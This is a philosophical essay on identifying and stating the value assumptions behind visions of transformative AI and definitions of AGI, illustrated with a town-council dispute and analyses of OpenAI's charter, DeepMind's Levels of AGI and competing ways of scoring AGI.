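# Making the value assumptions in visions of transformative AI explicit for collective deliberation

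## What a value assumption about transformative AI is

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People disagree about whether and when it will come, and about what would make it good. Writers on the subject often predict what AI will do and then recommend that governments or companies hurry, slow down or stop, without stating the value assumption behind the recommendation, which is their judgement about what is worth having.

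Suppose two members of a town council, Ruth and Daniel, both believe a forecast that within ten years AI systems will do most paid jobs as well as people do, and for less money. Ruth calls that future a success, because nobody will have to spend forty hours a week on work they would never have chosen. Daniel calls it a loss, because most people he knows owe their standing in the town to work that others rely on, and a monthly payment would not restore it. Better data on AI would not settle their disagreement, since they already agree on what it will be able to do.

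Ruth's reasoning, written out, has four lines:

1. Within ten years AI systems will do most paid jobs as well as people do, at lower cost.
2. When that happens, most people will have at least their present income without a job.
3. A life in which nobody has to work for a living is better than the life most people lead now.
4. So the town should help to bring the systems in.

The forecast about jobs and the guess about incomes are factual assumptions. They are premises about what is or will be the case, and evidence could in principle settle them. Line 3 is a value assumption, a premise about what is good, fair, important or acceptable, without which the conclusion does not follow. Without it, Ruth has a prediction about changes in jobs and incomes but no reason to welcome them. Daniel can keep the first two lines, replace the third with the premise that people need others to depend on their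 work, and conclude that the town should keep the systems out of some jobs.

We can't tell from a verdict alone whether it rests on a factual premise or a value assumption. Daniel might also have said "loss" because he expects the owners of the machines to keep the savings. He would then disagree with Ruth about line 2, where evidence from other towns could help. A value assumption also doesn't have to look like a moral principle. When a writer says that a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe is low enough to go ahead, the estimate is a factual claim, but the judgment that it is "low enough" is a value assumption.

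A vision is an account of a future, with or without transformative AI, that presents that future as likely, desirable or something to avoid. Ruth's four lines are a short vision. Published visions run to thousands of words, and their value assumptions are harder to pick out.

Many of those published visions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested label for AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of tasks. AGI is defined by what a system can do and transformative AI by its effect on society, so one could arrive without the other. A system might equal people at most tasks but change little for years because firms adopt it slowly, while a narrower system might disrupt a whole economy. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a study of long-term technological prediction, treats whether AGI will transform society as a prior question to whether the transformation will help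 or harm. It contrasts "transformationalists", who expect that continued AI development will inevitably have a profound effect, with a more mixed group of "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. It attributes their dispute to subjective, philosophical differences over the history and future of technological change. Even so, the premise that AGI will transform society is a factual assumption, because future events could show whether it is true, although nobody can yet.

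The term "AGI" itself carries values. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) points out, following earlier critics, that this assumes other kinds of work are less valuable. The definition doesn't count nursing an ageing parent at home, for example. The paper traces the problem partly to the word "intelligence", which is a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, as "health" and "well-being" do. Anyone who defines it must therefore decide which abilities are worth having. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports of a quite different test, an agreement under which OpenAI would reach AGI only with systems that could generate at least $100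 billion in profits. The paper doesn't offer its own definition because the dispute over the term is part of its subject.

### The claim and its two parts

In their 2024 paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard the value-laden assumptions in an account of AGI as "choices that admit legitimate disagreement through competing values" rather than as flaws. They also say that making value assumptions explicit, to oneself and to others, "often makes for better individual and collective decisions".

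"Legitimate disagreement" can be read as what philosophers call reasonable disagreement, which persists among informed people who argue in good faith. On that reading, the claim does not imply that all value assumptions are equally good. The three authors want to resist conceptions of machine intelligence that they consider harmfully narrow, and they state their own commitments, including democracy, participation and epistemic justice (roughly, fairness in whose word people believe and whose concepts shape common knowledge). They classify only definitions of AGI and human-level AI, not whole visions. Extending their claim to visions is a small inference, since they treat each definition as expressing a picture of the technology worth building.

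The part of the claim about legitimacy and the part about decisions don't imply each other, so a reader who accepts the first still needs separate reasons to accept the second. Someone could respect both Ruth's and Daniel's values but fear that stating them in a council meeting would harden the two people's positions. Someone else could think value assumptions are mistakes and want them made explicit so that analysts can remove them.

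The paper argues for stating value assumptions openly but does not test whether doing so leads to better decisions. Its sentence on better decisions opens with "We believe", and no experiment or comparison of decisions follows. The paper's method is to read definitions closely and sort them by the choices they involve. This can reveal an assumption in a text but cannot measure what happens when people state it.

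Anyone testing the claim would first have to define "better". A decision can be better because its results are better, because the people who made it understood it more fully, or because those who must live with it had a fair say. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues lean towards the last of these, since they say they emphasise reflection in order to reach more legitimate ways of determining which values AI should have. A council could improve on that measure and still choose badly. The claim is also only that decisions are "often" better, so the outcome of a single meeting where everybody had declared their values could neither refute nor confirm it. The effects on individual and collective decisions may differ too. Ruth might think more clearly once she has written down line 3, while the council as a whole finds it harder to agree.

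Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think transparency about value choices in AGI is desirable but would probably not be enough to let most people imagine a different future, so they also look to participatory methods. They draw on Elabbar's work on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Elabbar argues that disclosing the value choices in these reports fails to empower many of the people with a stake in them, because someone who knows nothing about carbon accounting cannot use the disclosure to work out an alternative that fits their own values.

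### Who supplies the visions

The heads of AI companies have the largest audience. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from late 2024: *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI, about a thousand words long, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, about ten times that length. Barkett reads both as sociotechnical imaginaries, a term from science and technology studies for collectively held, institutionally backed visions of a desirable future reached through science and technology. Despite their different styles, Barkett finds that both essays present the arrival of AGI as the next stage of history. Altman and Amodei mostly don't mention futures with a different pace or with other institutions in the lead, so they never have to argue against them. The poor and the sick of the developing world appear as beneficiaries but have no part in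 describing the future.

That analysis is based on a close reading of two texts, and Barkett says the method cannot establish whether readers are persuaded. The analysis also fits Amodei's later writing less well. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) turned to the risks and explained that the earlier essay was meant to give people "something inspiring to fight for", which describes a vision as something other than a forecast.

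Forecasters, philosophers, campaigners and critics also supply visions. Forecasters publish dates and probabilities and leave readers to add the value premise. Philosophers ask what a good outcome would be. Campaigners and critics differ widely. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares three sources, all of which accept that AI could transform society. One, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sees a threat of human extinction and calls for strict limits. Another, the Distributed AI Research Institute, neither fears AI as an existential threat nor celebrates it as a source of growth. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* criticizes the term AGI, which it says companies such as OpenAI adopted in the 2010s and made central to their marketing.

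Three examples from 2026 illustrate how much these visions vary and how close they now are to legislation. On 7 January, Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposed that society should aim for a condition from which it can still reach many good futures, rather than fix on a final one. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly, partly to give the public time to deliberate. On 30 November, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Amodei followed this with an outline for a law, and Representative Greg Casar responded that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

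The November exchange has the same structure as the quarrel in the town council, with more premises. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" is a factual assumption and "undesirable" is a value assumption. His reasons also mix the two. His claim that AI will bring great benefits is partly a prediction and partly a judgement about what counts as a benefit. His claim that authoritarian states must not build it first is a judgement, but it rests on a prediction that they would build it if others stopped. He also wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that his company would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Whether AI can be built safely is therefore a crux for him, meaning a question whose answer would change his view of the dispute. Casar's demand depends on the premise that no benefit could justify a system beyond human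 control. Amodei may well accept that premise. If he does, much of their disagreement is over the factual questions of whether companies can keep such systems under control and whether a ban would hold.

Legislators and citizens need to know this when they weigh the two proposals. If Congress adopts a speed limit or a ban, it also adopts the value assumptions behind it, whether or not anyone has named them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry that when large corporations alone promote their visions of AGI, corporate power decides whose values win, and nobody has had to justify the result to the people who will live with it. Amodei also writes that society must have a say, but this agreement leaves open how society should have it.

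### Three things called pluralism

The word "pluralism" soon comes up in discussions of how to handle such differences, and it has three meanings. One is the fact that people and institutions hold different values, as Ruth and Daniel do. Hardly anyone denies this fact.

Value pluralism, a much more controversial idea, is the philosophical theory that there are several basic values that cannot all be reduced to one scale. If it is true, Ruth could feel the conflict on her own, without Daniel. She might care about both free time and being useful to others, and have no common scale for weighing one against the other. Disagreement between people does not establish the theory, since some of them could be wrong.

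Pluralism can also be a policy of keeping several goals open. In 2025, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommended that AI researchers pursue many worthwhile goals by many routes. The field might, for example, spread its computing resources more evenly instead of putting most of them into AGI. Their argument relies on the fact that people hold divergent values, and doesn't require the theory that values can't be reduced to a single one. Forethought argues for a similar policy on the grounds that every generation's ideal society has looked bad to its descendants, so committing to ours would be rash. Even someone who believes that happiness is the only basic value could support keeping options open for that reason.

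The policy also has exceptions, unlike the fact and the theory. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues allow that strong consensus on one goal may become crucial where people must act together, as in the climate crisis. A value pluralist could support a single goal in an emergency without giving up the theory. So when somebody defends a decision about AI as "pluralist", it helps to ask whether they mean the fact, the theory or the policy. The fact that people disagree does not show that society should keep every option open, and a policy with many goals may still leave out the goals of people who had no part in drawing it up.

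### The order of the work

Someone running or judging a public process on AI can do the work in six steps. The order matters, particularly at the start, because Ruth and Daniel could otherwise spend a whole evening discussing the meaning of work when they disagree only about who will get the money.

1. Find the value assumptions in each vision, including those its author has left out.
2. Separate them from the factual assumptions, and mark the premises that contain both.
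3. Compare the visions by putting the same questions to each, such as who benefits, who bears the risk and who decides.
4. State the value assumptions openly. Participants do this for their own views as well as for the published visions.
5. Deliberate, which means exchanging reasons among people who must decide together, as distinct from voting or bargaining alone.
6. Decide, by a procedure that works even though some of the participants still disagree.

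## Whether value assumptions are errors or legitimate choices

A council would have little reason to discuss value assumptions about AI if they were simply mistakes that an analyst could remove from the forecasts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) argue that the assumptions can't be removed, because every account of AGI depends on somebody's view of what is valuable. Their three arguments for this vary in strength, and even if all three succeed, they show only that we can't avoid values. We would need a further argument to show that people who choose different values can each be reasonable.

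### Intelligence as a thick concept

Thick concepts such as "cruel" both describe and evaluate, while thin ones such as "wrong" condemn an act but hardly describe it. The argument that "intelligence" is thick, and that this matters for AGI, has four lines:

1. To call behaviour intelligent is both to describe it and to rate it as good.
2. So anyone who defines or measures intelligence must decide which behaviour deserves that rating.
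3. People define AGI by comparing it with human intelligence.
4. So anyone who defines or measures AGI makes a value judgement.

Line 2 is the easiest to attack. The philosopher Ernest Nagel pointed out in *The Structure of Science* (1961) that a person can judge whether something meets a standard without approving of the standard. A technician who finds that a blood sample is anaemic has compared it with a norm, and would report the same result whether the patient was a friend or an enemy. A tester could likewise define general intelligence as a score above the human median on ten named tests, and then report which systems reach it. Some psychologists similarly treat *g*, a statistical factor in human intelligence research, as mere shorthand for the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others.

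A score for general intelligence depends on which abilities the tester chose to measure and how much weight each one got. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on a century of test results, and gives each a weight of 10% "to prioritize breadth". The theory describes which abilities people have, but it doesn't establish that speed at simple tasks should count for as much as reasoning about new problems, or that manual skill should count for nothing. The paper states these choices openly, and a reader can accept them. But anyone who treats the 57% it gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as a measure of how close that model is to general intelligence has accepted the weights as well.

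A tester could avoid the thick-concept argument by calling the measure a "ten-test score" instead of "intelligence", though far fewer people would then care about the result. So values enter when somebody chooses a measure and names it after something people value. Reading a score off the measure afterwards can be purely factual.

### What is worth building

AGI is also a technology that people propose to build, and whether something is worth building depends on what is good and for whom. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues infer from this that no conception of AGI can be free of political, social and ethical priorities.

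The inference doesn't always hold, because not everyone who describes AGI recommends it. A researcher can define AGI in order to measure it without favouring it, and some campaigners define it in order to have it banned. The inference does hold for the many accounts that present AGI as a goal. For example, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, begins with the potential of AGI to speed up scientific discovery and calls AGI a "critical milestone".

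Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also answer the neutral observer by arguing that measures change what people build. They cite the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, who found that once organisations arrange their work and money around a common scale, people take it for granted and begin to produce what it measures. Universities respond to rankings in this way, and an AI company can train its next model to do well on a benchmark. Debbie Hopkins and Tim Schwanen made a similar criticism of the levels of driving automation, which engineers introduced to simplify communication about self-driving cars. They argued that the levels promoted a single, expert-led vision of the future of transport.

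This reply shows that a measure of AGI can affect things people value. It doesn't show that the person who devised the measure made a value assumption. A forecaster whose figures nobody uses may also have no such effect. The argument is therefore strong against anyone who sets AGI as a target but weak against someone who only tries to predict it.

### The cost of being wrong

Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this risk makes value judgements part of a scientist's job. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, he reasoned, but no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we want more assurance that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt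 buckles has no defects.

Rudner's opponents defend the value-free ideal, the view that scientists should keep moral and political values out of their assessment of evidence. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject a hypothesis. They can report how probable it is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. A batch of vaccine might go to children or to laboratory monkeys, with different consequences if it is faulty, so the scientist who tests it can't set one standard of proof that suits every use.

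Rudner had anticipated this, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 70%. Jeffrey's side can answer that being 70% confident of something is not the same as accepting a second claim about one's confidence. In 2000, Heather Douglas raised a more serious difficulty, which arises at an earlier stage of research. In studies of rats fed dioxin, pathologists had to decide whether borderline slides of liver tissue showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours would raise more false alarms, while leaving them out would miss more real harm. Any probability they reported afterwards would depend on that choice.

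Gregor Betz defended the value-free ideal against this objection in 2013. He argued that scientists can hedge their claims until they are beyond reasonable doubt. The pathologists could publish one result that counts the doubtful slides as tumours and another that doesn't. But a heavily hedged report may be too vague to act on, and somebody still has to choose which findings go into it. Jeffrey's and Betz's advice is still a good rule for experts who advise a public body. A forecaster who told the town council only that the risk from AI was "acceptable" would be making a decision that belongs to the council. A range of probabilities, with the assumptions behind each end, would let Ruth and Daniel decide how much risk to accept.

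Blili-Hamelin and colleagues apply the same argument to definitions as well as claims. They argue that social and political values should influence which definition of intelligence we accept, because a definition that favours certain goals, tasks or beings could have large social effects. They concede in a note that it is unclear whether definitions of AGI are scientific claims. This is the argument's weak point, because a definition is neither true nor false, so nobody can accept a false one by mistake.

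The argument does hold if a decision depends on the definition. Otherwise, it shows only that words have consequences. For example, a law might require outside inspection of every system that counts as AGI. Under a demanding definition, dangerous systems may escape inspection, while under a lax one, harmless systems will wait months for it. Deciding which error is worse requires a value judgment, as it did with the drug and the belt buckles.

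### The case for operational definitions

An operational definition defines a concept by how it is measured. The best-known one for AGI comes from *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper usually called "Levels of AGI", which draws six principles from a review of nine existing definitions. Under these principles, a definition should concern what a system can do rather than how it does it, and should cover both how well the system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. It should require mental tasks but not physical ones, and should count what a system could do even if nobody has deployed it. It should also use realistic tasks that people value, and mark stages of progress rather than a single endpoint. At the "Competent" stage, for example, an AGI performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median skilled adult.

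People who want opposite things from AI can use such a scale together, because whether a system has reached a level doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Companies can use it to compare models, and regulators can write it into rules. Ruth and Daniel could discover that they disagreed about the value of work, not about the machines, only because they shared an account of what the machines would do.

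Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that Morris and colleagues begin with the apparently neutral aim of a common language and then bring in values. For example, Morris and colleagues require tasks to be ones people value, including socially and artistically, and they leave out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the exclusion of physical tasks unexplained, which is a little unfair, because Morris and colleagues do say that most definitions concentrate on mental tasks and that robotics lags behind. Neither point shows that cooking or lifting a patient matters less, though. The objection defeats a purely operational definition of AGI, but Morris and colleagues don't offer one and never promised to do without values.

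Later versions have changed the method more than the principles. The September 2025 revision keeps all six principles and renames the fourth level from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". The larger change came in March 2026, when Burnell and colleagues proposed testing systems on ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and reporting the percentage of people whom the system outperforms on each. They don't combine the results into a single score, and they describe the list as a starting point. Their comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because many real tasks draw on schooling. This comparison is more useful to an employer who wants to know whether a system can do office work than to a reader who wants to know how the system compares with human beings in general.

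Blili-Hamelin and colleagues respond to operational definitions mainly by arguing that one measure can't be assumed to serve every purpose equally well. Morris and colleagues want a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, but the best standard for one of these may not be the best for another. Someone who thinks human extinction is the greatest risk would look for different abilities than someone who worries about the harm AI already does.

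Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, supplies figures that bear this out, although he wrote for another purpose. He objects to the way Hendrycks and colleagues add up their ten scores, because excellence in mathematics can then make up for having no long-term memory. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages. If the scores are s₁ to s₁₀, then

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

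When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down further. At p = 0, the formula is replaced by its limit, the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of all ten scores. Fourati's measure averages M(p) over every p from −1 to 1.

| Way of combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Halfway to the geometric mean (p = 0.5) | 16% | 50% |
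| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's average over p | 7% | 24% |

The test results are the same in every row. (Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is one point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues print.) Even the treatment of a single zero makes a large difference. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories, and one zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number and gets 16%. With a floor of 1% instead, Hendrycks and colleagues' published scores would give about 39%.

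Fourati argues that his 24% is the more faithful figure, partly because it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, where versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. But percentages on two different scales can be close by chance, and choosing ARC-AGI-2 as the yardstick is another decision about which ability matters most. It is more useful to ask what the number is for. A firm that wants help with separate short tasks may find the arithmetic mean a fair guide, because it can use the system's strengths and work around its weaknesses. A firm that plans to leave the system unsupervised for months should care a great deal about the zero for memory. A risk assessor might ignore all five rows. Morris and colleagues warn that a system could acquire strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning, a danger that comes from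 the system's highest score and is hidden by any average.

A profile like the one Burnell and colleagues propose deals with much of this. It reports separate results and lets each user decide how to weigh them, as Jeffrey wanted scientists to do with probabilities. Someone must still choose the ten faculties and the people used for comparison, but those choices are few and visible, and a defender of operational definitions can't reasonably ask for more.

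### Two traps

In their 2025 position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six traps that keep AI researchers from choosing good goals. Two of them concern hidden values. One is the "Illusion of Consensus", in which people use a shared term in a way that falsely suggests they agree about goals. For instance, two companies may both say they are working towards AGI when one means a machine that learns as a child does and the other means a machine that earns money.

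"Presuming Value-Neutrality" is the mistake of treating a goal as purely technical or scientific when it also involves political, social or ethical considerations. The paper's example is the attempt to define "universal intelligence". The best-known proposal, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By this definition, a machine that covered the world in paperclips could be extremely intelligent, because the worth of its goal doesn't count. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in 2024 that leaving out the worth of goals is itself a choice about values. It favours machines that carry out their designers' aims over machines that could question them.

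Neither trap implies that researchers should agree on a definition. The 2025 paper mentions privacy, which some scholars think is useful to disagree about because people can then adapt the concept as technology changes.

The paper also states the strongest objection to its own argument, that better definitions could avoid the traps while AGI stays the goal of the field. It credits Morris and colleagues with a serious attempt and admits that it can't rule out success, but gives three reasons for giving up the goal anyway. People often want AGI as a goal because it would unify the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. The term also attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it. And the pursuit of AGI draws attention from people's needs to the technology. The first two are reasons for caution about the term more than proof that no careful use of it could work. The third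 leads to a difficulty. The paper suggests that if researchers do want one overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings, but Ruth and Daniel would both accept that goal and still disagree about everything that divided them before. The phrase alone therefore creates an illusion of consensus, though the paper does call for democratic processes to settle what benefits people.

### Why informed people can disagree about values

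Accounts of AGI involve values, as argued above, but one side in a dispute over values may still be mistaken. John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), explained how sincere and competent people can reach different conclusions without anyone being careless or selfish. He called the sources of such disagreement the burdens of judgement. The evidence may be complex and conflicting. People can agree on which considerations matter but weigh them differently. Their concepts are vague in borderline cases, and their life experience affects their judgement. Often there are good reasons of different kinds on both sides, and no society has room for everything worth having.

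Most of these apply to the council. If Ruth spent twenty years in a job she hated while customers thanked Daniel every day, they will weigh leisure and usefulness differently, and neither has misread a document or made a logical error. Rawls was writing about religious and philosophical doctrines in a constitutional democracy, but his list also applies to disagreements about technology because it describes the limits of human judgement in general.

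Isaiah Berlin gave a different reason in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). He held that some ends are equally ultimate and conflict with one another, so choosing one means losing something of real value. Philosophers call values incommensurable when no common unit measures them both. Such values can sometimes still be compared. Daniel would surely give up one useful job to save a hundred lives, even though usefulness and survival have no common unit.

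Ruth Chang argued in 2002 that two options can be "on a par", a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal. Suppose the council compares a future with a great deal of free time and a future full of useful work, and finds neither better. If the two were equally good, any small improvement to one, such as longer library hours, would make it the better one, but few people would change their minds over library hours. If the futures are instead on a par, two people may choose differently and neither be wrong. Critics answer that "better" is merely vague in such cases, or that one future is better and we don't know which. The example doesn't show which explanation is right.

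Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, have a more general objection. Many people once defended slavery in good faith, and they were wrong. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that people would hold similar moral beliefs if they knew all relevant facts and reflected without distorting influences. If he was right, today's disagreements about AI may rest on mistakes that we haven't yet found.

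Disagreements over value assumptions can be legitimate even if some of the assumptions are mistaken. If two doctors read the same scan and only one sees a tumour, one of them is wrong. But until they know which, each has reason to listen to the other, and neither may simply overrule the other. Calling a view legitimate means that someone has reached it in a way that entitles it to a hearing. It doesn't mean that the view is as good as the alternatives, and other people can go on arguing that it is mistaken.

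Realists have a further reason to want disagreement in the open, since it helps people find errors. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, collect four reasons disagreement improves knowledge. People with different backgrounds bring different information and make different mistakes. Members of marginalised groups who have reflected together on their situation may notice things that others miss. People who disagree have to produce evidence and examine each other's, and groups that argue do better on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Finally, learning that a well-informed person disagrees with you is often a reason to be less confident.

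Fazelpour and Fleisher apply this to how developers build AI systems. When the people who label online posts as abusive disagree, developers commonly keep the majority's answer and discard the rest. But the minority may include those who know most about the matter, and models have wrongly marked posts in African American English as toxic. Disagreement helps most in complex and uncertain tasks and little in routine ones, and only when it is relevant to the task. Differences between people can also cause friction and slow a group down.

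Their paper synthesizes earlier research and doesn't test a new procedure. Much of the evidence concerns questions that have a right answer, such as the card puzzle. The claim that argument also improves people's judgement about what is good is an inference, and a realist can draw it more easily than someone who thinks there is nothing to discover. Whether disagreement should lower a person's confidence also depends on one's theory of value. If there is a truth about the value of work, Ruth should become a little less sure of her view when she finds that Daniel, a sensible person, rejects it. If their two futures are on a par, she can keep her preference and need only stop thinking that he has made a mistake.

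### Testing a value assumption

Some value assumptions don't deserve this respect. Three tests help to pick them out:

- **Correct facts.** Would its holder still accept it after learning the relevant facts?
- **Coherence.** Does it fit the holder's other commitments, including those their own conduct shows?
- **Justification.** Could the holder defend it to the people who bear its costs, with reasons that take their interests seriously?

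The test of justification resembles T. M. Scanlon's view that we should live by principles nobody could reasonably reject. It doesn't require persuading everyone, since people may resist a fair arrangement because they want one that favours them more. We need this test because a well-informed and consistent fanatic could pass the other two.

One version of Daniel's premise is that the town should keep some jobs for people even where machines would do them more cheaply. He already accepts the forecast and believes that incomes will hold up, so correcting him on those points wouldn't change his view. He would have to reconsider if people in other towns lost their jobs but kept their neighbours' respect, so he passes the test of facts for now. Ruth may then ask why he owns a washing machine. He can say that nobody's standing in the town depends on washing his shirts by hand, and that he cares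 only about jobs in which people know whom they are helping. He can tell residents who would pay more for some services that they too may want a place where others need them, that the list of protected jobs will be short, and that poorer households won't pay the extra. Some will vote against him, but he has offered them a reason that takes account of their lives, so his premise passes. Ruth's might pass too, and the tests don't determine which is better.

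Suppose a consultant advises the council to count only paid work when it decides whom AI should help, arguing that unpaid work contributes nothing. Her premise fails all three tests. It is false, because many residents can go out to work only when a relative looks after their children. Her advice also conflicts with her stated aim of improving residents' lives, which unpaid care plainly does. And she would have to tell a man who nurses his father at home that he will get no help because nobody pays him, which describes his problem without giving him a reason to accept it.

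She could defend a narrower version, since paid work is a sensible thing to count if the council wants to predict wages or tax receipts. The same defence applies to OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to economically valuable work, when people use it to forecast the labour market, but the same objection applies when they use it to decide what AI is for.

### Turning the argument on its authors

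Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call for democracy, inclusion and epistemic justice in deciding the future of AI, but these are value assumptions too. A critic may say that the authors treat everyone else's values as open to dispute and then ask for their own to govern the process.

They are consistent, because they never claimed that value assumptions are flaws, and they state their own, as they ask others to do. But stating a value openly doesn't justify it, and somebody who thinks that a few experts should decide about dangerous technology will want an argument for deciding collectively.

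The 2024 paper draws an argument from the philosophers John Dewey and Elizabeth Anderson, who see democracy as a way for people to solve common problems intelligently. Through voting and dissent, those in charge learn where a policy has gone wrong. Anderson's example comes from Bina Agarwal's research on community forestry groups in India and Nepal. Some groups admitted one person from each household, usually a man, and held meetings when women were busy with housework, although women were the main users of the forests. Excluding women made the groups less fair and less effective. Someone who cares only about results therefore has a reason to include the people affected. This argument is weaker for transformative AI than for forests. Villagers can see within a few years whether the trees are growing back, but a society that makes an irreversible mistake with AI may get no chance to learn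 from it.

The paper and the advocate of expert rule also disagree less than it seems. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call specialist knowledge indispensable and don't want a referendum on every question. They could agree that engineers should judge whether a safety measure works, but they deny that engineers alone should decide which benefits justify which risks.

Some disagreement will remain. The test of justification assumes that people burdened by a decision should be given reasons for it, and there is no neutral standpoint from which to refute someone who denies this. Whoever runs a public process on AI also has to choose its rules before the participants agree on anything. They can at least list the values in those rules alongside those in the visions under discussion, and let participants challenge both. If Daniel thinks the council should give extra weight to people whose jobs are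 at risk, or Ruth thinks it should leave the technical questions to engineers, each can argue for that at the same meeting.

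## Finding the value assumptions in a text

Before the council can argue about the values in a published vision, someone has to find them. Authors seldom point them out, and readers who share an assumption tend not to notice it. Four procedures can help: comparing definitions, coding longer texts for the picture of the future they contain, studying what people do with a vision (vision assessment), and asking whom a plan leaves out (boundary questions). These procedures identify candidate assumptions, but to show that a conclusion depends on one, the reader must also write out the argument, replace that premise, and check whether the conclusion still follows.

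OpenAI is a convenient example because it publishes a definition of AGI, a statement of principles and a plan. In August 2026, its charter still defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the same wording in a March 2019 copy.

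### Comparing definitions

Read alone, a definition of AGI can pass for plain description. Its choices are easier to see beside a definition whose authors chose differently. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues sorted the differences between published definitions under nine headings. (Their summary table has eight, because there they treat economic value as one kind of outcome.) A reader can use the taxonomy like this:

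1. Take one definition and answer a question for each dimension, writing "not stated" where the text gives no answer.
2. For each answer, look for a published definition that gives a different one.
3. Ask which abilities, people or machines would count for more under the other definition.

The first step, applied to the charter, gives these results:

| Dimension | Question | OpenAI's charter |
|---|---|---|
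| Economic value | Is economic value what makes a task count? | Yes |
| Embodiment | Must the system do physical tasks? | Not stated; it depends on how one counts "most" work |
| Process or outcome | Must it work as a human mind does? | No, only results count |
| Generality | How wide a range of tasks must it cover? | Most economically valuable work |
| Individualism | Does the comparison concern one person or a group, working alone or among others? | Not stated; "humans" could mean either |
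| Intelligence as means only | Must it judge which goals are worth pursuing? | Not stated; "autonomous" doesn't settle it |
| Measurability | Can anyone test for it in practice? | No test given |
| Choice of tasks | Which tasks matter most? | Those with economic value |
| Use of *g* | Does the definition borrow the general factor from human intelligence research? | No |

The second step compares the charter's definition with its rivals. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test in which a system must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested measuring the share of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Both tests are economic, but a system could pass the first through skilled speculation and still be unable to work in a hospital laundry. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak wanted a machine that could go into an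 average American home and make coffee, which a system might fail to do even if it outperformed people at most office work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares machines with the combined intellect of humanity as well as with single people. This matters for the charter's word "humans", because a system that outperforms any one accountant may still do worse than a firm of accountants who check each other's work.

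The value assumption in the choice of tasks is often the hardest to notice. In 2023, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models had already achieved "the most important parts" of AGI. Their value assumption is in the words "most important". They acknowledged that the models were weak at arithmetic and at keeping to facts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the two didn't explain why these abilities matter less than translation or writing code, and that Gary Marcus, another researcher, considers arithmetical and logical reasoning necessary.

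The comparison is good at catching omissions but less good at explaining them, since two authors may leave out physical tasks for different reasons. An omission may also not reflect a value assumption at all. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues allow that many of the choices are differences of emphasis, and they concede in a note that whether a machine needs human-like processes to get human-like results is an empirical question. Someone who leaves processes out of a definition may therefore be waiting for evidence. A definition also doesn't show what its author wants done.

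### Coding texts for shared pictures of the future

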